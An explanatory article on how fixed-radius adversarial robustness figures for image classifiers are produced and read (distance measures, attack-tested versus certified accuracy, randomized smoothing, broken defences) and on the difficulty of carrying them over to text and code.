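# Interpreting fixed-radius adversarial robustness figures for text and code

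## How a fixed-radius robustness figure is produced

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to notice could make such a network return a different label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine-learning system err.

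To measure robustness, testers usually decide in advance how far an attacker may change each input, then count how many test inputs the model still gets right. The result is a fixed-radius robustness figure, such as "70% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10" (CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing). Text and program code have no pixel values, so anyone who wants to apply such a figure to them first has to know how it was produced.

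### Four pixels and a radius

Take a greyscale image of only four pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white):

120, 64, 200, 31

A classifier labels it correctly. An attacker now brightens the first pixel by 8, darkens the second by 6 and leaves the other two alone:

128, 58, 200, 31

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered and the classifier gets wrong. The threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and may change, determines whether the example counts against the classifier.

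*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which require a particular wrong label. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, on the long-standing security principle that a defence should not depend on staying secret. The standard image figures are for untargeted white-box attacks.

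The perturbation set contains every version of an input that the threat model permits. Suppose each pixel's value may change by at most 8. Each pixel can then take 17 values (eight lower, eight higher, and the original), so the perturbation set of the four-pixel image contains 17⁴ = 83,521 images, including the original. The radius is 8, the largest distance from the original that the set includes.

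A computer can check 83,521 images quickly. But a CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. The same rule permits up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of it (a number about 3,780 digits long), which is too many to check one by one.

### Three distances for one change

"No pixel may move by more than 8" is only one way to measure distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three that researchers commonly use. For the change above, which is (+8, −6, 0, 0), they come out as follows:

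- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value: max(8, 6, 0, 0) = 8.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(8² + 6² + 0² + 0²) = √100 = 10.
- L0 is the number of pixels that changed at all: 2.

In a colour image Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once for L0 even if all three of its colour values moved.

Most papers rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so the L∞ distance of 8 becomes 8/255, about 0.031, and the L2 distance of 10 becomes about 0.039. The L0 distance stays at 2, because rescaling doesn't affect how many pixels changed. The units are easy to get wrong. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a radius of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The 8 is on the 0-to-255 scale and the 0.3 is on the 0-to-1 scale, so the MNIST radius is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10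 radius, even though its number is smaller.

A reader cannot convert a robustness figure under one distance into a figure under another, because each limit permits images that the other forbids. The customary L2 radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 stays within an L∞ limit of 8/255, but the L2 distance is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by half the full range stays within the L2 limit but is about sixteen times the L∞ limit.

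The choice of distance measure also shifts the scores a good deal, so a percentage reported without it means little. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean accuracy under attack of 53.44% for 98 models at L∞ 8/255, and of 76.36% for 20 models at L2 0.5. The two groups contain partly different models, but Bunzel also regards the L2 limit as the weaker threat.

### Where 8/255 came from

The custom goes back at least to Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested their CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 8. They explain that the perturbation set should be small because it should capture images that look alike to a person, but they give no argument in the main text for choosing 8 over, say, 6 or 12.

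In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted thresholds already established in the literature, on the condition that the true label should stay the same for every image within the radius. They used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. *SORA* (2026) still uses 8/255 on most of its datasets, "similar to all previous works", and drops to 3/255 only for a set of greyscale tissue images, where a larger change might alter the true label.

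A radius of 8/255 seems small enough, by a wide margin, to leave an image's label correct. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes changes of 16/255 to CIFAR-10 images as barely detectable, and changes of 30/255 as large enough to make the class hard to recognise. That judgement is based on looking at sample images, not on a trial with viewers. Carlini and colleagues say that most CIFAR-10 images become completely unrecognisable at an L∞ distance of 0.2, or 51/255. How far a real attacker would be willing to change an image is a separate question, and none of these papers derives the radius from it.

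### From altered images to percentages

With the perturbation set fixed, testers search it for images that the model gets wrong. The basic search method is projected gradient descent. In Mądry and colleagues' version, the program starts from a random point in the perturbation set and computes, for every pixel, whether slightly raising or lowering its brightness would make the model's answer worse. It moves every pixel one small step in the harmful direction, pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the radius, and repeats. With steps of 2 and a radius of 8, a pixel that starts at 120 and keeps rising reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. Their hardest test on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps.

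RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a package of four attacks. As Croce and colleagues describe it, two are versions of projected gradient descent with different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one (Square Attack) works without gradients. The four run in sequence, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

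In the formulas, n is the number of test inputs, yᵢ is the correct label for input xᵢ, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for xᵢ, and a(xᵢ) is the altered version of xᵢ that attack a produces. "Count" means the number of inputs that meet the condition.

**Clean accuracy** = count[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ] / n

**Attack-tested accuracy** = count[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ for every attack a in the test ] / n

**Certified accuracy at radius r** = count[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and a proof exists that f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ within r of xᵢ ] / n

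**Attack success rate of a** = count[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, but f(a(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ ] / count[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

**Union success rate** = count[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, but f(a(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ for at least one attack a in the test ] / count[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ]

This list omits the quantity of most interest, true robust accuracy. It is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly throughout the perturbation set, whether or not anyone has found an attack or a proof. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for single-layer networks. The attack-tested figure gives an upper bound on it, and the certified figure gives a lower bound.

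An attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, so attack-tested accuracy can only be too high. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that it depends on the date of the test, since it reflects the best attacks available then. A certifier (the procedure that looks for the proof) can fail to prove something true, so certified accuracy can only be too low, provided the proofs are valid. In order of size:

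certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack-tested accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

The certified formula requires a correct label as well as a proof because a model can be robust without being accurate. Mangal and colleagues define local robustness at an input as the label staying constant within the radius, whether or not the label is right. A model that labels every input "cat" is perfectly robust by this definition. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks start giving every input the same label under adversarial training (training on attacked images). On a test with ten equally common classes, such a model has a certified accuracy of 10%.

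### A test with 1,000 images

Suppose a supplier tests a model on 1,000 images at radius 8/255. The model labels 950 correctly when nobody has touched them. After the attacks it still has 700 right, and a certifier finds proofs for 500. The images fall into four groups:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 50 |
| Right at first, wrong after at least one attack | 250 |
| Right after every attack, but without a proof | 200 |
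| Right, with a proof | 500 |

Clean accuracy is 95%, attack-tested accuracy is 70% and certified accuracy is 50%. True robust accuracy on these images at this radius therefore lies between 50% and 70%. The 200 images in the third row account for this entire range. A better attack that broke 60 of them would lower the upper bound to 64%, and a better certifier that found proofs for 100 of them would raise the lower bound to 60%. These bounds hold only when the attack-tested and certified figures come from the same model, images and perturbation set.

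The attack success rate in this test is 250/950, or 26.3%, and the attack-tested accuracy is 70%. The two don't add up to 100% because the success rate is calculated over the 950 initially correct images, while accuracy is calculated over all 1,000. Multiplying the initial accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives the attack-tested accuracy: 0.95 × (1 − 0.263) = 0.70. Carlini and colleagues point out that some papers require the original input to be correctly classified and some do not. For the same test, a supplier who divided the 250 by all 1,000 images would report a success rate of 25%, and one who also counted the 50 initial errors as successes would report 30%.

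The union counts an image once if at least one attack breaks it. Suppose the 250 broken images came from two attacks. The first broke 180 and the second broke 150, including 80 that the first also broke. The separate success rates are 18.9% and 15.8%. The union is 180 + 150 − 80 = 250 images, or 26.3%, which can't be found by averaging the two rates. A supplier who ran only the first attack would have reported an attack-tested accuracy of 77%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the corresponding accuracy, which it calls "ensemble accuracy". This is the share of images that the model gets right both clean and under each of four attacks.

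### Current figures at 8/255

The undefended network on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and an attack-tested accuracy of 0.0%, so without special training, a strong attack succeeds on essentially every image. Mądry and colleagues reported 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under their hardest attack, and the leaderboard lists their method at 44.04%. As of April 2026, the top entry is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues presented in 2024, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% attack-tested accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first.

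Bunzel names a different model, MeanSparse, as the most robust. MeanSparse adds an operation to the Bartoldson network and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack alone. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced for each model. A further attack lowers MeanSparse to 73.10%, slightly below the Bartoldson network's 73.71%, which is therefore the best current figure.

Small differences in the test change these numbers too. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a fixed quarter of the test images, left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and reports that its accuracies are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. A half-point difference between two suppliers who tested separately probably means nothing.

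Robust models also tend to have lower clean accuracy, which a robustness figure alone doesn't measure. Across the 98 models at 8/255, Bunzel finds a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, on average 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design.

All of these leaderboard scores are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues chose to measure only attack-tested accuracy, because certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin. The leaderboard has no certified figure for the 73.71% model, so the only lower bound it gives for that model is zero. In 92nd place is a small five-layer network with 44.73% clean accuracy, whose designers trained it so that its robustness could be proved. Its certified accuracy is 32.24% and its attack-tested accuracy is 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points.

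## Establishing what the figure guarantees

A supplier could quote either the small network's certified 32.24% or the leading network's attack-tested 73.71% as "robust accuracy", so a reader first has to find out whether a figure is certified or attack-tested. They should then check which model and inputs the proof or attacks covered, how the figure changes at other radii, and whether it applies to other distance measures.

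### Certified or attack-tested?

Researchers use "certified" for three different things, so the word alone doesn't establish what a figure guarantees. Mangal and colleagues list a training method that tries to minimise the model's worst-case errors, a measurement on a test set (certified accuracy), and a check that runs on each input during use and makes the model decline to answer if it fails. Certified training alone proves nothing about any particular input, so a supplier who has used it still needs to run a certifier on the finished model.

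Certifiers also differ in how certain their proofs are. A deterministic certifier analyzes the network's arithmetic and, if sound, never certifies an input that an attacker could break. A probabilistic certifier uses random sampling, so a small share of its certificates may be false. Mangal and colleagues put the usual minimum confidence at 99.9%.

A supplier with a real certificate can name the certifier and, if the certificate is probabilistic, give the number of samples and the error probability. Without those details, the safest assumption is that the figure comes from testing against attacks.

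### Randomized smoothing, step by step

The best-known probabilistic method is randomized smoothing, in which a model labels many noisy copies of an image and predicts by majority vote. Earlier work had proved guarantees for it, but *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote alone. At the time, randomized smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet photographs.

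The procedure starts from an ordinary classifier, the "base" classifier:

1. The tester chooses a noise level σ and makes noisy copies of the image by adding an independent random number to every pixel value. The numbers come from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. The base classifier labels 100 copies. The most common label becomes the candidate.
3. The base classifier labels 100,000 fresh copies, and the tester counts the votes for the candidate.
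4. From that count the tester calculates a lower confidence bound, p. With an error probability α of 0.001, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the candidate's true share of the vote is below p.
5. If p is one half or less, the certifier abstains. Otherwise it returns the candidate label and the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a share of the distribution into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Half of the distribution lies below the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0. About 99% lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

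Take σ = 0.5, on the scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and suppose the base classifier labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "truck". The lower bound is then about 0.99, and the radius is

R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

The vote therefore stays "truck" for every image within an L2 distance of 1.16. Other bounds give these radii:

| Lower bound on the vote share | Certified L2 radius at σ = 0.5 |
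|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | none (the certifier abstains) |
| 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and if an attacker moves the image, the cloud moves with it. Nobody knows where in the cloud the wrong answers are, so the proof assumes the worst arrangement that fits the vote, in which they all lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. If 99% of the cloud is on the "truck" side, that boundary is 2.33σ from the centre, or 1.16. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 leaves "truck" with at least 91% of the vote, and one who moves it by 1.0 leaves at least 63%. The share cannot fall to one half until the image has moved by 1.16.

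This argument does not depend on how the base classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size. However, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a simple classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer however far the input is moved, but whose certified radius is close to zero.

The formula treats every vote against the winner as a vote for a single rival. A certifier can instead put a separate upper bound on the runner-up's share, which gives R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(winner's share) − Φ⁻¹(runner-up's share)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this version can certify a radius even when the winner has less than half the vote. For example, if the winner's share is at least 45%, the runner-up's is at most 20%, and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.18.

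### The ceiling on the radius

Even a base classifier that labels every noisy copy correctly gets a finite radius, because 100,000 unanimous votes can't prove that the next would agree. With n unanimous votes the lower bound is α^(1/n), so for 100,000 samples and α = 0.001:

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(0.99993) ≈ 3.8σ

With 100,000 noisy copies per image and σ = 0.5, the largest possible certificate is about 1.9, however good the model is. Adding copies raises this limit very slowly, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million per image. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies, so 24 million would take about an hour at the same speed.

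The ceiling is a quick way to catch mistakes. The summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists a certified accuracy of 19% on ImageNet at radius 2.0 for a model with σ = 0.5, but that radius is above the model's ceiling. In the appendix, that model has 0% at radius 2.0, and the 19% belongs to the model with σ = 1.0. The difference would matter to a buyer, because the σ = 1.0 model has a clean accuracy of 44%, compared with 57% for the σ = 0.5 model.

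Sampling is slow, so the method in *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) predicts the radius instead. In the paper's error analysis, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one on 19% to 23% of test images, by about 27% to 37% on average. A predicted radius is an estimate, so a reader shouldn't accept it as a certificate.

### What the certificate covers

The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random sampling, if it returns a label and a radius R for an image, the smoothed classifier gives that label to every image whose L2 distance from that image is less than R.

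The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over many copies of each image. If a supplier certifies the smoothed classifier but installs the base classifier, which looks at each image once, the installed model has no guarantee. Voting slows each prediction, so Cohen and colleagues also tested it on ImageNet with only 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds per image. The classifier gave no answer on 12% of the test images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

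An attacker who moves an image to just inside the certified radius may be able to split the vote almost evenly and make the model abstain. A certificate makes a wrong label there very unlikely, but it doesn't ensure that the user gets an answer.

Each certificate also covers only one image, so a new photograph has none until someone runs the certifier on it. A certified accuracy of 50% is still a reasonable estimate for new images of the same kind, but the user can't tell from it which of those images an attacker could get the model to misclassify.

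The certified label may be wrong. In the 100-copy test, the classifier labelled 65% of the images correctly and 23% incorrectly, and the incorrect labels were the smoothed classifier's actual outputs, not sampling errors. A mislabelled image can also have a large certified radius. Certified accuracy excludes such images, but a supplier's figure for the share of images "certified robust" may include them.

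The distance is L2 because the noise is Gaussian. Other kinds of noise, such as randomly deleting words from a text, give certificates in other distances.

The error probability is usually small enough to ignore. Since α = 0.001 applies to each image separately, a test on 10,000 images should produce at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for these errors. It lowers a measured 50% on 10,000 images to 49.8%, with 99.9% confidence.

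### The record of broken defences

An attack-tested figure is only an upper bound on robustness and doesn't guarantee that stronger attacks would fail. How far such attacks could lower the figure depends on how hard the testers tried, and testers in this field have often not tried hard enough.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Projected gradient descent calculates the gradient to decide which way to move each pixel, and a defence can spoil that calculation without removing any adversarial examples.

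For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. A pixel at 118 becomes 112. Raising it to 119 makes no difference, so the calculated gradient is zero and doesn't show the attack which way to change the pixel. But raising it by 8, to 126, makes it round to 128, so the network receives a change of 16, twice as large as the change to the original pixel.

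Athalye and colleagues beat defences of this type by running the extra step normally but calculating the gradient as if it did nothing. Where a defence altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They stayed within the distance limits that each defence's designers had chosen. Leaving aside any adversarial training the designers had added, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the other. The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy, and a related method kept 15% at about half the radius.

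The natural remedy was for designers to test their defences with adaptive attacks, which are built to break a specific defence. By 2020 nearly all of them were doing so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from major conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although almost all had already been tested this way. Most ended up no better than a baseline model. The designers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

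Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their results don't estimate how often defences fail in general. More worryingly, they needed no new techniques to break them. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

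### What AutoAttack settled, and what it didn't

AutoAttack standardised a minimum level of testing. If every team runs the same four attacks at the same radius, their figures are comparable, and nobody can get a better score by choosing a weaker attack. AutoAttack also offers some protection against gradient obfuscation, because one of the four attacks doesn't use gradients.

AutoAttack is a fixed package that isn't adapted to any particular defence, and a further attack still lowered MeanSparse's score. A supplier that reports an AutoAttack score should also report the result of an attack designed for its model, preferably by people who didn't build the model.

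The attack results themselves can show that an attack wasn't working. Athalye and colleagues list five signs:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which has more information.
- An attack with no limit on distance still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the radius finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack found none.
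- A larger radius doesn't raise the attack success rate.

If a supplier's results show any of these, the true accuracy is probably lower than the figure. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the figure is accurate. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case, but researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list can't be conclusive, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

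More recent work hasn't made attack-tested figures much easier to trust. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of defences and successful attacks, and finds no defence that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed multimodal systems (images as well as text). Adversarial training has held up under attack, but it scales poorly to larger models and doesn't transfer from one threat model to another. Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which emphasises computer vision, reports that common robustness metrics poorly indicate how models perform against real attacks.

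Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that attack-tested accuracy can rank models wrongly. The score depends on the attack, and designers may have trained a model on images altered by much the same attack that the testers use, so the model with the higher score may not have the higher true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy doesn't fix this, because it depends heavily on the type of model. Mu and Lim add that few models make real progress on both attack-tested and certified accuracy at once.

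### One radius or a whole curve

Accuracy at one radius is a single point on a robustness curve, which shows how accuracy falls as the attacker's limit grows. Two models' curves can cross, so the choice of radius can decide which one looks better. Cohen and colleagues certified these three smoothed models on the full CIFAR-10 test set:

| L2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
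| 0 (unaltered images) | 77% | 66% | 47% |
| 0.25 | 61% | 55% | 41% |
| 0.50 | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 22% | 22% |
| 1.50 | 0% | 8% | 14% |

The σ = 0.25 model leads the σ = 0.50 model by six points at radius 0.25 but trails it by seven at 0.75, so a supplier of either model would prefer to quote the radius where theirs leads. At the customary radius of 0.5, the two models score almost the same. The σ = 0.25 column contains zeros because the largest radius that can be certified for that model is 0.95. The zeros don't mean that an attacker can break every image at radius 1.

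When a figure comes from running an attack, the curve also helps show whether the attack works. At an L∞ radius of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so no model can stay above 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. If a supplier's curve levels off well above 10%, the attack is failing.

Papers on smoothing often condense the curve into one number, the average certified radius, which counts wrongly labelled images as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop using it. They compare two imaginary models on a test with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One gives every input the same label, so it is right on half of them. The other correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input.

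With 50 samples per input, the useless model has the higher average radius, 0.565 to 0.544. With 100 samples the better model leads, 0.756 to 0.750, but from 200 samples on the useless model is ahead again, starting at 0.913 to 0.909. This happens because the radius grows very steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. Raising a vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, so a designer can improve the average by working on easy images and giving up on hard ones.

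Sun and colleagues found that published training methods neglect the hard images in this way. They surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised their model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on this average alone. A buyer given an average radius should ask for the curve.

### From one distance to another

Although percentages don't convert between L2 and L∞, a reader can work out the largest L∞ limit that fits entirely inside a certified L2 limit. If an attacker moves all d values in an image by the same amount t, the L2 distance is t × √d, and no other change within the L∞ limit t goes further. So an L2 certificate of radius r covers every change up to r/√d in L∞. For a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image:

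0.5 / √3072 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255

This is less than a third of the customary 8/255, and the figure shrinks as images get larger. For an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the same certificate covers only 0.33/255. It doesn't cover brightening the whole photograph by one level out of 255, a change nobody would notice.

An L2 certificate on CIFAR-10 must reach a radius of 1.74 to cover every L∞ perturbation of up to 8/255. None of Cohen and colleagues' models has a certified accuracy above 14% at radius 1.5, so none can exceed 14% at 1.74. The models' actual robust accuracy at 8/255 may be much higher, but their L2 certificates can't show it.

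Converting an L∞ certificate to an L2 one loses even more. An attacker limited by L2 distance can put the entire change into one value, so an L∞ certificate of 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Cohen and colleagues note that an L2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An L2 certificate of 0.5 therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can change even one pixel freely.

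Attack results carry over the opposite way, from a smaller perturbation set to any larger one that contains it. Every image within L∞ distance 8/255 of the original is also within L2 distance 1.74, so the network with 73.71% accuracy at L∞ 8/255 can't have higher accuracy at L2 1.74.

### Counting failures instead of ruling them out

Worst-case proofs take a lot of computation and often give low figures, so some researchers instead show that failures are rare, which is called probabilistic robustness. Mu and Lim call a model probabilistically robust at an input if it mislabels no more than a set share κ of the altered versions within the radius, where every version is equally likely.

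A probabilistic guarantee takes much less computation to test than a worst-case one. If a tester draws 688 random versions of an image and the model labels all of them correctly, the share of failures is below 1% with 99.9% confidence. Randomized smoothing also samples at random, but it uses the samples to prove that the majority vote has no failures within its radius. A probabilistic test of an ordinary model estimates how common failures are without removing them.

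Rare failures may be enough for an attacker. The four-pixel image with a radius of 8 had 83,521 permitted versions, and a tolerance of 1% allows the model to fail on 835 of them. For a CIFAR-10 image, the number of permitted failures has about 3,778 digits. Random sampling may never find one of these failures, but projected gradient descent searches for them directly. Probabilistic robustness suits changes that nobody chooses, such as sensor noise or dust on a lens, if the random versions resemble the changes that occur in practice.

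Mu and Lim also object that the measure is hard to interpret. The tolerance κ needs its own justification, and because no finite sample can establish the share of failures exactly, the tester has to add a second parameter for the chance of being wrong. The result is a level of confidence that the probability of failure is within κ. They propose a metric based on hypothesis tests, called tower robustness, as a cleaner way to estimate how likely a model is to fail. A supplier who quotes any figure of this kind should state the tolerance, the confidence level and how the tester drew the random versions.

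## Checking whether the radius limits the real attacker

A certificate or a strong attack can show how a model behaves inside the radius, but not whether an attacker would stay inside it. For images, the radius serves three purposes. It keeps the correct label the same for every altered version, so nobody has to relabel them. It represents a limit on the attacker, who either can't make a larger change or doesn't want anyone to notice one. It also gives every model the same test, so a buyer can compare them.

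A radius can preserve the label, make models comparable, or reflect a real attacker's limits, and it can do one of these without the others. On CIFAR-10, 8/255 seems to preserve the label and makes models comparable, but the papers that adopted it didn't derive it from what an attacker can do. For text and programs, a reader has to check first that the distance makes sense for that kind of input, then check each of the three properties separately.

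### Distances between sequences

L∞ and L2 come from subtracting one image from another, value by value. A sentence or a program is a sequence of symbols, and its length can change. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, illustrate the problem with four bytes, written in hexadecimal (base 16):

78 74 2D 00

A small pixel-style change might add −0.09, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.1 to four bytes. The result isn't a byte sequence, because a byte is a whole number from 0 to 255. Restricting the attacker to whole numbers doesn't help much, since bytes with neighbouring values can have opposite meanings. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, hexadecimal 74 is the instruction "jump if equal" and 75 is "jump if not equal".

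Now suppose the attacker inserts a single byte, 90, at the front:

90 78 74 2D 00

The two sequences have different lengths, so nobody can subtract one from the other, and the pixel distances are undefined. If the attacker also drops the last byte to restore the length, the distances exist but are large:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 74 | 2D | 00 |
| Altered | 90 | 78 | 74 | 2D |
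| Change in value (decimal) | +24 | +4 | +71 | +45 |

All four positions have changed, so the L0 distance is 4, the L∞ distance is 71 and the L2 distance is about 87.5. In a million-byte file, the same insertion would shift everything after it and could change nearly a million positions. Images have a similar problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving a picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one under any of these measures.

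Edit distance avoids the problem by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another (called Levenshtein distance when all three are allowed). The insertion above counts as one edit, or two with the deletion at the end, however long the file is.

### Radii around word embeddings

Some suppliers may quote an L2 radius for a text model. Neural text models turn each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a certifier can add noise to those numbers as it would to pixels. The certificate then covers nearby lists of numbers, most of which don't correspond to any word.

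Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, with "likes" at (1.0, 0.2) and the nearest other word, "loves", at (1.3, 0.6). The distance between them is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. If "He" and "cat" are also at least 0.5 from their nearest neighbours, a certificate of radius 0.3 around "He likes cat" covers infinitely many points but only one sentence, the original. An attacker who can only type words can't reach the other points. Inserting a word adds a whole new embedding, so a certificate of any radius excludes the longer sentence.

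*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover edits of any size, citing an analysis in *CERT-ED* (2024). The radius is also somewhat arbitrary. If a designer multiplied every embedding by ten and divided the next layer's weights by ten, every prediction would stay the same, but a radius of 0.3 would become 3.

Malware detectors have a similar problem when the radius applies to the features they extract from a program, because the radius can include feature values that no working program has.

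### Does the correct label stay the same?

A tester who alters an image needs to know the correct label of the result. Gilmer and colleagues describe the radius as a way to extend a label from one image to others. A person labels one image, and the tester assumes that every image within the radius has the same label. If the radius is too wide, some of those images have a different correct label, and the robustness figure counts wrong answers as correct.

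Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed this on MNIST's handwritten digits. At an L∞ radius of 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and raise the black background from 0 to 0.4, which is enough to weaken one digit and sketch in another. Their program took a digit, found the closest training image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. They also made some examples by hand. People then labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

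| L∞ radius | New digit, automated attack | New digit, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published model had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. When digits were altered within that radius, its labels matched those of human labellers on 60% of the automated attack's examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The second figure is about what guessing would achieve. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would keep the label "3" on images that people now read as "5".

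Tramèr and colleagues also found that the more robust a model was, the more often its labels for these images differed from people's. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset for which anyone had trained models to be robust at such large radii. A radius of 0.4 is almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, so the experiment gives little reason to doubt the usual CIFAR-10 figures.

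If perturbations within the radius change an image's correct label, the tester can choose a smaller radius. Word edits come in whole numbers, so the smallest useful radius is 1, and even that may be too wide. RS-Del (Huang et al.) gives an example: one substitution turns "He likes cat" into "He loves cat" or "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier labels the original "positive" with a radius-1 certificate, it must also label "He hates cat" "positive", so it cannot get both sentences right. Certified accuracy still counts the certificate as a success.

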